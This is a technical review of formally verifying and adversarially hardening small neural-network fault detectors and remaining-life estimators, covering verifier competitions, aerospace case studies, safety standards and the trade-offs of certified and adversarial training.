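Most recent work keeps branch and bound and tries to make each step more effective. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the input ranges within each case. In the toy example at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, consider the case x₂ > x₁. Since x₂ is at most 0.8 and x₁ is at least 0.7, both must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. With these ranges, plain intervals give m ≥ 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, a proof that previously required a well-chosen β.

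*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) improves the relaxation instead. Using a separate upper line for each ReLU doesn't account for the fact that two ReLUs may be unable to reach their lines at the same input. For the healthy reading at ε = 0.4, the separate lines allow the sum of the two ReLU outputs to be as high as x₁ + 0.8. A joint constraint can lower this limit to x₁ + 0.4, which gives m ≤ −0.2 without any split. Finding such constraints takes time, and the number of possible groups of ReLUs grows very fast, which is a reason to relax only some of them jointly.

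Other work addresses the order of the search. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses counterexamples to choose which ReLU to split next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) changes the order in which the search visits the cases. With a good order, the search can find an adversarial example much sooner, but the order helps less when the detector is robust, because a proof has to finish every case.

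Ren and colleagues save time by skipping cases. Bounds nearly always rise with each split, so their method fixes the signs of several ReLUs at once, checks whether the bound has become positive, and goes back if it fixed too many. On 500 problems from two image datasets, this reduced the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent. That is useful, but if each further unstable ReLU doubles the work, adding one would outweigh even a 30 per cent saving.

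*BaB-prob* (2025) instead applies branch and bound to probabilistic verification, which assesses how likely a random input is to satisfy the property. For ordinary sensor noise, this probability may be closer to what an operator wants to know. But it depends on the assumed noise distribution, and errors from drift or a badly mounted sensor may not follow that distribution.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduce memory use by dividing a network's weights among several graphics processors. On wide networks, this lowered peak memory per processor by 34 to 39 per cent without changing the bounds. Few embedded fault detectors need this. The bearing networks described earlier had to fit in 32 kiB of storage or less, so their weights take up very little of a workstation's memory. Verification of such detectors is more likely to run out of time than memory, because even a very small network can have too many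 unstable ReLUs when the window is long and ε is realistic.

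## What has been verified on diagnostic networks, and what approval bodies ask

Most published proofs about diagnostic networks concern estimators, which output a number such as remaining life, and few concern fault detectors, which name a fault. Both use the same layers, so the time a verifier needs on an estimator is a fair guide to the time it would need on a similar detector. But the share of inputs that pass for an estimator is a poor guide, because engineers choose the band that its output must stay inside, and a wider band lets more inputs pass. They can't relax the requirement for a detector, whose margin must stay positive.

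### Remaining life of a bearing

The best-known case is Collins Aerospace's convolutional network for estimating the remaining useful life of aircraft bearings, which the company studied with EASA. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) turns the network's requirements into formulas that a verifier can check. The requirements include stability, which means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the estimate, and monotonicity, which means that the estimate moves in the expected direction as the bearing wears.

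Ideally, both properties would hold for every possible input. To make the problem manageable, Kirov and colleagues check them only around the points of a test set, using sound bounds and simulations that search for counterexamples. They leave to later work how well these local results support the global claim. The same question arises for any fault detector whose proofs hold only around recorded windows.

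Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the trained networks and sample properties so that other researchers could test their verifiers on them. The networks have since joined the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe three versions with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 input values. In the robustness problems, 2 to 16 of those values change by 5 to 40 per cent, and in the monotonicity problems, the readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. A third type requires the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges.

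The 2025 competition used 62 of these problems. Six of the seven tools solved all of them, proving 39 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 23. The rules limit the total time allowed for a benchmark to six hours, so the average limit per problem was under six minutes.

This is encouraging for detectors of similar size, but only for narrow perturbation sets. Sixteen values are at most 4 per cent of the input, whereas a single bad sensor can alter 32 values in a Tennessee Eastman window. The figure of 39 out of 62 also combines three kinds of property at several perturbation sizes, so it isn't a certified accuracy for any one requirement.

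### Turbine life and battery charge

The turbine and battery models that Pal and colleagues verified with star sets are also estimators. They used four noise patterns, in which noise affects either one channel or all channels, at either one time step or all time steps. Each affected value may vary by a percentage of its recorded size.

For each time step, the verifier computes a range that contains every possible output, and Pal and colleagues compare it with the allowed band. Their first measure, percentage sample robustness, is the share of time steps at which the whole range lies inside the band. Their second, percentage overlap robustness, is the fraction of the range that lies inside the band, averaged over the time steps.

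Suppose the allowed band is 95 to 105 and the computed ranges at four time steps are 96 to 104, 97 to 107, 100 to 110 and 90 to 100. Only the first range lies entirely within the band, so sample robustness is 25 per cent. The shares of each range inside the band are 100, 80, 50 and 50 per cent, so overlap robustness, which is their average, is 70 per cent.

Pal and colleagues suggest the first measure for applications that need a conservative answer and the second for those that can tolerate some deviation. The second is hard to interpret as safety evidence. An overlap of 80 per cent does not mean that 80 per cent of the noisy inputs give an acceptable output, because the outputs may cluster at one end of the range. The overlap also depends on the verifier, since a looser bound widens the range even for the same network.

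They describe both measures as possible indicators of global robustness. That seems too generous, because both are averages over the time steps of recorded signals and guarantee nothing about unrecorded signals.

### Stress in an aircraft structure

The verifiers returned a definite result for every test point in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, an Airbus study by Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024). The study checked networks that predict the stress in parts of an aircraft from the loads on it. Maintenance schedules often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had similar flight histories, and they plan for the worst case. Scheduling maintenance for each aircraft individually would require calculating the stress from its own flights, and conventional simulations are too slow for that. The networks are a fast substitute for the simulations,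 so they are also estimators.

It has 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units and 81 outputs, which makes 76,641 weights and biases. The requirement lets every load vary by up to 5 per cent of its own value. Each stress output fᵢ may then move by

- at most 1, if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10;
- at most 5 per cent of |fᵢ(x)|, if |fᵢ(x)| > 10.

A test point fails if any of the 81 outputs moves further than this.

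Ducoffe and colleagues ran three methods in sequence on 1,000 test points. They used projected gradient descent to search for counterexamples, CROWN to try to prove robustness at the points where none was found, and a mixed-integer solver to settle the rest. The table shows the results for a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and another trained for 500.

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
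|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the mixed-integer solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the mixed-integer solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

On an Apple M2 Pro processor, CROWN took about two seconds for each network. In the longer-trained network, the 23 points that CROWN left undecided took 307 seconds, nearly all of the total time.

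The solver found no counterexample that the attack had missed, so for these points the upper bound from the attack equals the lower bound from the proofs, at 55.8 per cent for the first network and 55.2 per cent for the second. Few published studies give an exact figure. Ducoffe and colleagues expect attacks to find fewer counterexamples as they make the networks more stable, which would leave more work for the slower methods.

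Some of the failures behind the low pass rate of 55 per cent may come from the way the requirement is written. At an output of 10 the allowed movement is 1, but just above 10 it drops to about 0.5 and doesn't return to 1 until the output reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues report that counterexamples occur mainly where the output is above 10, and they suggest looking at looser limits. The networks were also research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was developing for use.

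In the perturbation set, each load varies in proportion to its value, so a load close to zero can hardly change. The proofs therefore do not cover a sensor with a constant offset, which would add the same error to small and large loads.

### A wildfire detector

The study closest to a real alarm is *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), which verified part of an airborne system from the defence company Elbit Systems that looks for new wildfires in infrared images. One network picks out suspicious regions. A second, with 92,481 parameters, takes two successive crops of 25 × 25 pixels and gives a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. This second network classifies images and does not diagnose machine faults.

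The first property is that a stronger fire signal should never lower the score. If b is the background and t the pattern of a fire, the input is b + αt, and the requirement is

f(b + αt) ≥ f(b + t) for every α from 1 to 2.

Standard verifiers take a range for each input value, so Refaeli and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network, with α as its only input, t as its weights and b as its biases. An engineer could verify a fault detector against sensor drift in the same way, by storing the recorded window in the biases and the shape of the drift in the weights. The verifier then needs a range for only one number, however long the window is.

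The verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved this property for 1,134 of 2,011 fire images and found counterexamples for the other 877. It took an average of 226 seconds per image on one processor core.

The 44 per cent failure rate can include cases where the alarm still sounds, so it is not a rate of missed fires. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a drop in the score from 0.95 to 0.94 violates the property but does not stop the alarm. The two sides of the requirement are equal at α = 1, so even a monotonic network has no slack there, and rounding error could affect the verdict. The published counts do not separate tiny drops from large ones.

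The second property is more useful for safety because it concerns the alarm itself. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the camera's optics blur it over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The amount of blur varies between cameras because of manufacturing tolerances. The property has four free variables, which are the fire's two position coordinates within the central pixel, the amount of blur and the fire's intensity. The score must stay above the threshold for every combination of their allowed values.

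With four, the verifier ran out of time on most queries, although each had a graphics processor and four hours. It proved the property for 548 images, found counterexamples for 212 and timed out on 1,251. The paper gives the number of queries as 1,698 in one place and 2,011 in another, and the outcomes add up to 2,011.

The average query also took longer than the 2,188 seconds the paper reports. That figure matches the total time of the solved queries divided by all 2,011 queries, so it counts each timeout as zero seconds. If every timeout used its full four hours, the average was about three hours and the experiment took about 260 days of processor time.

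A proof can therefore be hard even when only a few numbers are free to vary. The filters in the first layer cover 3 × 3 pixels, so the blurred patch affects 7 × 7 positions in each of 64 channels, or 3,136 values, compared with 330 hidden units in the whole Airbus network. The fire's brightness, position and spread also vary over their full operating ranges, which is a much larger change than 5 per cent.

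The blur proofs also rely on an approximation of the camera manufacturer's blur function. The function is too complicated for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and verified the two networks together. The imitation's error was below the sensor's noise on validation data, but its accuracy has only been tested, so the proofs apply to the imitated blur and only approximately to the real one. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the imitation as well.

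### Fault classifiers proper

The table collects the results with published counts.

| Model and property | Parameters | Free inputs | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing life, three properties | 60,000–262,000 | 2–16 in the robustness problems | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Aircraft stress, stability, 500 epochs | 76,641 | 216 | 552 | 448 | 0 |
| Wildfire, signal strength | 92,481 | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
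| Wildfire, blur | 111,002 with the blur network | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

None of these models identifies machine faults. Of the detectors described so far, researchers have formally verified only the satellite reaction-wheel detector of Longuet and colleagues. It has just 20 ReLU units, and therefore at most 2²⁰ (about a million) sign patterns, so an exact method could check them all if necessary. A convolutional detector for vibration signals can have thousands of units, so success on the satellite detector doesn't show that an exact search would finish on a convolutional one.

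The results on estimators are more useful, because they suggest that a verifier can handle a network with tens of thousands of parameters if the disturbance is small or affects few inputs. Verifying a fault detector takes somewhat more work, because it needs a separate bound for each wrong class, while an estimator with one output needs only an upper and a lower bound. The estimator results cannot show how many faulty windows a detector would still flag under disturbance. That would require verifying a fault classifier on faulty windows and publishing the share for which the alarm is proved to hold.

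### What the verifiers can do

The competition run by Kaulen and colleagues is the main public comparison of verifiers. In 2025 it had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended one. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so the tool CORA scored −40 on one benchmark of control systems after answering 11 problems correctly and one wrongly.

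The table shows how many properties each tool proved and refuted in the regular track. The last two columns show the number of wrong answers under two scoring rules.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong, exact rule | Wrong, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
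| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN won again. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on its combination of linear bounds and branch and bound, run on a graphics processor.

The organisers use two scoring rules because they met a new problem when replaying each counterexample on their own machine. Some counterexamples that broke a property on one kind of hardware did not break it on another, because the two round floating-point numbers differently. The exact rule accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the property on replay, while the tolerant rule also accepts one that misses by up to 0.000001. Switching from the exact rule to the tolerant one changed the scoring of 382 of SobolBox's supposed proofs from right to wrong.

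SobolBox samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developers call this result "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, it reported that the property held in 795, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647, so the two tools' results conflict on at least 362 problems.

A sound tool can also include a method that is not sound. NNV, the star-set tool that Pal and colleagues extended, now has an option for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of 200 problems with photographs, NNV reported 190 properties as proved, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the tools disagree on at least 19. NNV still got the highest score on that benchmark under the exact rule. Anyone who presents a verifier's output as safety evidence should therefore state which of the verifier's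 methods produced it.

The bearing estimator is the only diagnostic model in the competition, and its problems no longer distinguish the leading tools. Many fault detectors are recurrent networks, but none of the listed networks is, so the rankings don't directly show how well the tools handle recurrent detectors.

The competition took place again in Lisbon, with the results scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers again used standard file formats and ran all the tools on the same cloud service.

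### When a verifier is wrong

On most benchmarks, nobody knows the correct answers in advance. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers treat the property as true, so an error that all the tools share would go unnoticed. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* by building networks whose robustness they can prove on paper.

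One of their constructions uses the function

g(x) = t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b).

When x lies between a and b, both ReLUs output zero and g(x) = t. If every input first passes through a function like this, the rest of the network receives the same numbers for every point in the perturbation set. The output therefore can't change, however large and complicated the network is, but a verifier still has to derive this.

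Another construction uses pairs of ReLUs in which either can be zero, but never both at once. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately allows the impossible case where both are zero, so its bound is too low, as the interval bound was on the toy detector.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust problems, allowing ten minutes for each problem. The 168 problems that use ReLU or convolutional networks are the most relevant to small fault detectors. PyRAT solved 143 of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT 142 each, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105. The tests ran without a graphics processor, so the results may understate what some of the tools can do. On an older benchmark of 90 problems with simple digit classifiers, the best tool solved 47 within six minutes.

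Some verifiers also reported counterexamples to properties that were true. In one group of tests, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact ε at which a network fails, then set ε to 0.999 times that value. For the toy detector at (1, 0.5), the exact value is 0.5, so the test would use 0.4995. The smallest margin in the resulting square is 2 × 0.5005 − 1 = 0.001. The detector is robust there, but a tool with a numerical tolerance larger than 0.001 could report that it isn't. A user can detect this error by running the network on the claimed counterexample.

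The opposite error, classifying a network as robust when it is not, is more dangerous. One popular verifier made this error when Troxell and colleagues set ε slightly above the exact value. They traced it to a bug in how the tool handled conditions joined by "or" and worked with its developers to fix it.

This bug matters for fault detectors because the competition's format describes a failure in that way, as the score of class 1 exceeding that of the correct class, or the score of class 2 exceeding it, and so on. An estimator's requirement has the same form, since its output can fail by falling below the band or rising above it. A false proof also provides no counterexample to replay, so the user cannot easily notice the error.

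An engineer can use both tests on the actual detector. For a few windows, a mixed-integer solver may be able to find the exact ε at which the answer changes. The chosen verifier should then prove robustness slightly below that value and find a counterexample slightly above it. Requiring a margin larger than the verifier's tolerance also helps, as does repeating important proofs with a second tool of a different design. In the long term, Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

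The experiments also refine what makes a proof hard. A large share of unstable ReLUs had little effect on the rate of timeouts when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs. To count such inputs, Troxell and colleagues use

d = (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²,

where g is the gradient of the margin. This equals 1 if a single input matters and 100 if 100 inputs matter equally. It takes one gradient per sampled point to compute, so an engineer could use it to compare candidate detectors before starting any long verification runs.

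### What approval bodies ask

EASA treats proof as one way to meet its objectives. Its project with Collins Aerospace concluded in April 2023 that formal methods, or mathematical proof techniques, can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. These are among the certification objectives in Issue 2 of the agency's concept paper on machine learning. The project's report does not recommend specific methods or tools, and says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. EASA planned to use the results in a research project on approving machine learning, launched in 2022 with Airbus Protect and two other partners.

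Ducoffe and colleagues read the agency's guidance as favouring formal methods for both the trained model and the version that runs on the device. The guidance is still a concept paper and has no legal force of its own. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, already covers the use of formal methods for conventional programs.

The aviation industry's own document on machine learning is ED-324/ARP6983, written jointly by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. It was still a draft when Longuet and colleagues used it in 2025. Both this document and EASA's guidance use the term "stability", so a local robustness proof could be described in the terms of either.

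ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, goes furthest toward proof. It describes how to choose and apply formal techniques to assess the robustness of neural networks. But the standard is voluntary and doesn't specify which products need a proof.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to systems that contain machine learning. To follow it, a manufacturer must make a safety argument supported by evidence, which can come from tests as well as analysis. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full international standard needs.

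ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in functional safety more generally, including industrial equipment. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. It classifies uses of a model partly by how much a safety function depends on the model. This matters for fault detectors because one that advises a maintenance team needs much less evidence than one that shuts down a turbine.

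Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is law. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through measures such as backup systems. The article also explicitly requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but it does not require a mathematical proof. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the duties on high-risk systems start later.

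Many fault detectors will fall outside the article. It applies to a detector that is a safety component in, for example, the supply of water, gas or electricity, and the Act's introduction lists water pressure monitoring as one such component. A model that only helps to schedule bearing replacements would usually not qualify. The article does not apply directly to aircraft equipment, which comes under separate aviation rules.

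None of these documents sets a value of ε or a minimum share of inputs for which a proof must succeed, so a developer with Airbus's 55 per cent could not look up whether that is enough. The developer has to propose both numbers and defend them to an assessor. ε is easier to defend if it comes from the error limits in the sensors' datasheets than from a research paper on a different machine.

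## Whether adversarial training keeps a detector accurate

A developer whose detector fails too many attacks or proofs can retrain it, usually by adversarial training, which trains the detector on altered windows as well as recorded ones. Only the weights change, so the retrained detector needs no more memory or time on the device than the old one. But it often makes more mistakes on clean data. Most machines are healthy and undisturbed most of the time, so those extra mistakes can outnumber the ones the training prevents.

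### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a small average loss on the recorded windows. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every window:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of max { J(θ, x′, y) : x′ in B(x, ε) }.

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Software alternates between the two:

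1. Take a batch of recorded windows and their labels.
2. Attack each window, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the current weights.
3. Compute how the loss on the altered windows changes with each weight.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then take the next batch.

Training has to rerun the attack from scratch for every batch, because an adversarial example that fools the detector with its old weights may not fool it with the new ones. Each PGD step computes one gradient, so training with ten steps needs eleven gradients per batch instead of one, and a ten-minute training run would take nearly two hours.

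Suppose adversarial training can change only the constant in the toy detector's formula for m. With attacks limited to ε = 0.6, the lowest m an attack can produce near the faulty reading (1, 0.5) is −0.2. Raising the constant from −1 to −0.7 lifts that value to 0.1, so no attack within this limit can hide the fault. But it also raises the highest m near the healthy reading (0, 0) from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes false alarms easier to cause.

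No other choice of weights would satisfy both requirements, because the reading (0.5, 0.2) lies within 0.6 of both the faulty reading and the healthy one, and the detector can assign it only one label. The two perturbation sets start to overlap at ε = 0.5, half the distance between the readings.

PGD may also miss the true maximum. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and that the resulting networks are hard to verify and often do worse against stronger attacks.

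### Training for a proof

Certified training replaces the attack with a verifier, which computes a lower bound on the detector's margin over the whole perturbation set. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed from that bound. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it far enough guarantees robustness on the training windows.

With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a margin m. At the toy example's faulty reading, the clean margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. With ε = 0.3, the true worst margin of 0.4 gives 0.51, and the interval bound of −0.1 gives 0.74. Adversarial training would minimize the loss of 0.51, and certified training the loss of 0.74.

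Certified training tends to produce a different kind of network, one on which simple bounds lose little. The detector

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1

ignores temperature, so its interval bounds are exact, and they prove robustness up to ε = 0.5 at both the faulty and the healthy reading. The original toy managed only 0.25 with intervals. But the new detector reports "normal" at (0, 1.5), where the original correctly reported a fault from the unusual temperature. It has become easy to verify by ignoring a sensor.

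Adding a third unit, 2·ReLU(x₂ − 0.75), would let the network detect that fault again without weakening either proof. So the loss of accuracy here is avoidable, and comes from the network's size and training. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of a real detector.

Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, yet they give the best results in training. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. With tighter relaxations, the loss jumps and is harder to minimise, and training with intervals produces networks on which intervals are tight. Intervals also take far less computation than ten PGD steps.

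Training on intervals from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how Gowal and colleagues dealt with this. They raised ε to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data and used the mixed loss

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss),

with κ falling from 1 to 0.

More recent methods combine interval bounds with an attack. MTL-IBP minimises α times the interval loss plus (1 − α) times the loss under PGD. With α = 0.1, the toy's interval loss of 0.74 and PGD loss of 0.51 give a combined loss of about 0.54. SABR uses PGD to choose a small box inside the perturbation set and computes interval bounds only for that box. For the toy, a box one-tenth as wide, with x₁ between 0.70 and 0.76 and x₂ between 0.47 and 0.53, gives a margin of at least 0.34.

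These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds, so a small training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Certified accuracy remains valid because a verifier checks the finished network separately, and only inputs it proves robust count. Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with one that trains the network to give the same probabilities on an attacked input as an adversarially trained teacher gives on the clean input. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features.

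All these methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing them at a single setting is misleading. Suppose one setting gives 80 per cent clean and 60 per cent certified accuracy, and another gives 75 and 65. Neither is better in general. A third with 74 and 62 is worse than the second on both measures, so an engineer can discard it. The settings that remain after all such eliminations form the Pareto front.

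Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned each method on image data to find its best trade-offs between clean accuracy and certified robustness. They often found settings that beat the published results on both measures, so part of the accuracy loss reported earlier came from poor tuning. With every method properly tuned, recent progress also looked smaller than the methods' developers had claimed, especially at larger ε. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy had to stay high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. This tuning takes a lot of computation for image classifiers, but fault detectors that fit in 32 kiB train quickly, so their developers could do it more easily.

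Certified training does not always lower clean accuracy. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a network trained on small pictures of clothing that reached 89.1 per cent clean accuracy, comparable to ordinary networks of the same type, and 83.65 per cent certified accuracy. But ε was only 0.25 in Euclidean length, or about 0.009 per pixel when all 784 pixels change equally. Recurrent detectors face a further difficulty because, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, these training methods hardly worked beyond ReLU networks until very recently.

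### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Pozdnyakov and colleagues compared more defences on fault detectors than any other study described here. Their data contain 100 simulated runs for each of the 28 faults. Each run has 2,000 time steps and passes gradually from normal operation to the fault. They trained three networks on windows of 32 steps from the 52 sensors:

- a perceptron, the plain fully connected type, with 3.45 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 0.89;
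- a gated recurrent network with 205,000 parameters and a clean accuracy of 0.91;
- a temporal convolutional network with 152,000 parameters and a clean accuracy of 0.90.

At 20 values of ε up to 0.3, they attacked each network with coin-toss noise, the fast gradient sign method, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and one gradient step computed on a substitute network. At ε = 0.015, the fast gradient sign method cut accuracy to 0.60 for the perceptron, 0.55 for the recurrent network and 0.57 for the convolutional network. The substitute attack was nearly as effective without access to the networks' weights, cutting accuracy to 0.65, 0.71 and 0.62 respectively.

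The study then tested five defences. Adversarial training used equal numbers of clean and attacked windows. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, cleaned each window before the detector read it. Input quantisation rounded each reading to one of 32 levels. Gradient regularisation penalised scores that change quickly with the input. The fifth was defensive distillation. Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose the settings using the convolutional network, then applied them to all three networks.

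The clean accuracy after adversarial training depended heavily on which attack supplied the examples.

| Attacked windows used in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| One gradient step, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| One gradient step, ε up to 0.3 | 0.78 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 |
| PGD, ε up to 0.3 | 0.77 |

Pozdnyakov and colleagues report that training at ε = 0.1 alone gave no protection at 0.05 or 0.2, so the second row does not show robustness gained without losing accuracy, although it appears to. The failure at 0.2 is unsurprising, because the training never covered changes that large. The failure at 0.05 means the detector is not robust at 0.1 either, because every change of up to 0.05 is also a change of up to 0.1. The one-step attack moves nearly every reading by exactly 0.1, and the network had probably learned to recognise windows altered in that way.

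Pozdnyakov and colleagues also propose combining one-step adversarial training at ε = 0.1 with input quantisation. Clean accuracy stayed at 0.89 with 256 quantisation levels (8 bits) but fell to 0.79 with 32. They conclude that the combination protects well against most attacks, but not PGD at large ε.

The next table shows the convolutional network's accuracy under the most damaging of the six attacks at each ε. The first results column instead shows its accuracy under the mildest random noise, which is close to its clean accuracy.

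| Defence | Noise, ε = 0.015 | Worst attack, 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training (PGD, ε up to 0.3) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Input quantisation, 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
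| Distillation | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Combination, 256 levels | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Only adversarial training with PGD preserves accuracy well across the whole range of ε. At ε = 0.24, close to the 0.25 that corresponds to the thermometer specified to ±0.5 °C, its accuracy is 0.74, compared with 0.22 for the unprotected network. The combination works well at very small ε but loses considerable accuracy well before ε becomes large. On the perceptron, its accuracy under PGD falls from 0.83 at ε = 0.015 to 0.54 at ε = 0.06.

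### Whether the attacks suited the defences

Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe no attack adapted to a particular defence, and their results contain several of the warning signs of gradient masking. The clearest case is distillation, which they call a gradient-masking technique. At ε = 0.015, the distilled perceptron keeps an accuracy of 0.89 under a single-step gradient attack or PGD but only 0.57 under the substitute attack, which is lower than the unprotected perceptron's 0.65.

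With quantised inputs and ε = 0.30, the convolutional network's accuracy is 0.81 under DeepFool and 0.71 under Carlini–Wagner, but shifting readings up or down at random lowers it to 0.45. These shifts belong to the same perturbation set, so both attacks missed changes that are easy to find by chance. The likely reason is that the attacks search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and rounding then moves the window back across it. The one-step attack moves every reading by the full ε and lowers accuracy to 0.29.

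The autoencoder shows another of the signs, because an attack that uses more knowledge does worse against it when it should do at least as well. At ε = 0.30, the substitute attack reduces the protected recurrent network's accuracy to 0.52, while PGD, which uses the weights, leaves it at 0.74. Pozdnyakov and colleagues see great potential in autoencoders, but without an attack designed to pass through both the autoencoder and the recurrent network, nobody can tell how much of the 0.74 is real robustness.

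For the combination, accuracy under the substitute attack rises from 0.70 at ε = 0.03 to 0.74 at ε = 0.12. True robustness cannot rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.12. An attack at ε = 0.12 that kept the best perturbations found at ε = 0.03 would have left accuracy at 0.70 or lower.

The convolutional network adversarially trained with PGD shows none of these signs. At ε = 0.30, its accuracy stays between 0.72 and 0.76 under the six attacks. Random noise does the least damage, and PGD does slightly more damage than a single-step attack. This agrees with what Athalye and colleagues found for adversarial training. I would trust this row of the table most, although its figures are still only upper bounds on accuracy under attack.

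Small differences in any of these results deserve little weight, because the published figures appear to contain two copying errors. For the unprotected perceptron, the figures for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are identical at all eleven values of ε listed. For the perceptron with quantised inputs, accuracy under PGD rises from 0.53 to 0.74 and then falls to 0.38 as ε grows.

### What accuracy hides about missed faults

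Accuracy is the benchmark's only measure, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.77 could mean very different things to an operator. Suppose that 30 per cent of the test windows are normal and the 28 faults share the rest equally, at 2.5 per cent each. A detector that stopped recognising five types of fault would lose up to 12.5 points, nearly the whole drop. If the loss fell entirely on normal windows, 13 more of every 30 normal windows would raise a false alarm. If the detector only confused faults with one another more often, the operator would hardly notice.

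The accuracy under attack is ambiguous in the same way. A network that detects the obvious faults with a very large margin and classifies the subtle ones as normal would have a mediocre clean accuracy that hardly changes with ε. The adversarially trained networks may be doing this, since their accuracies stay between 0.71 and 0.77 at every ε. A breakdown by fault type would show whether they are.

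Even taken at face value, the exchange pays off only if disturbances are common. At ε = 0.03, the worst attack leaves the unprotected convolutional network with 0.47 and the adversarially trained one with 0.76. If a share p of all windows carries such a disturbance and the rest are clean, the two networks are equally accurate when

0.90(1 − p) + 0.47p = 0.77(1 − p) + 0.76p,

which gives p ≈ 0.31. An attacker would have to alter nearly a third of all windows before the retrained network made fewer errors overall. This treats all errors as equal, and a plant where one missed fault costs more than a thousand false alarms would need a different calculation.

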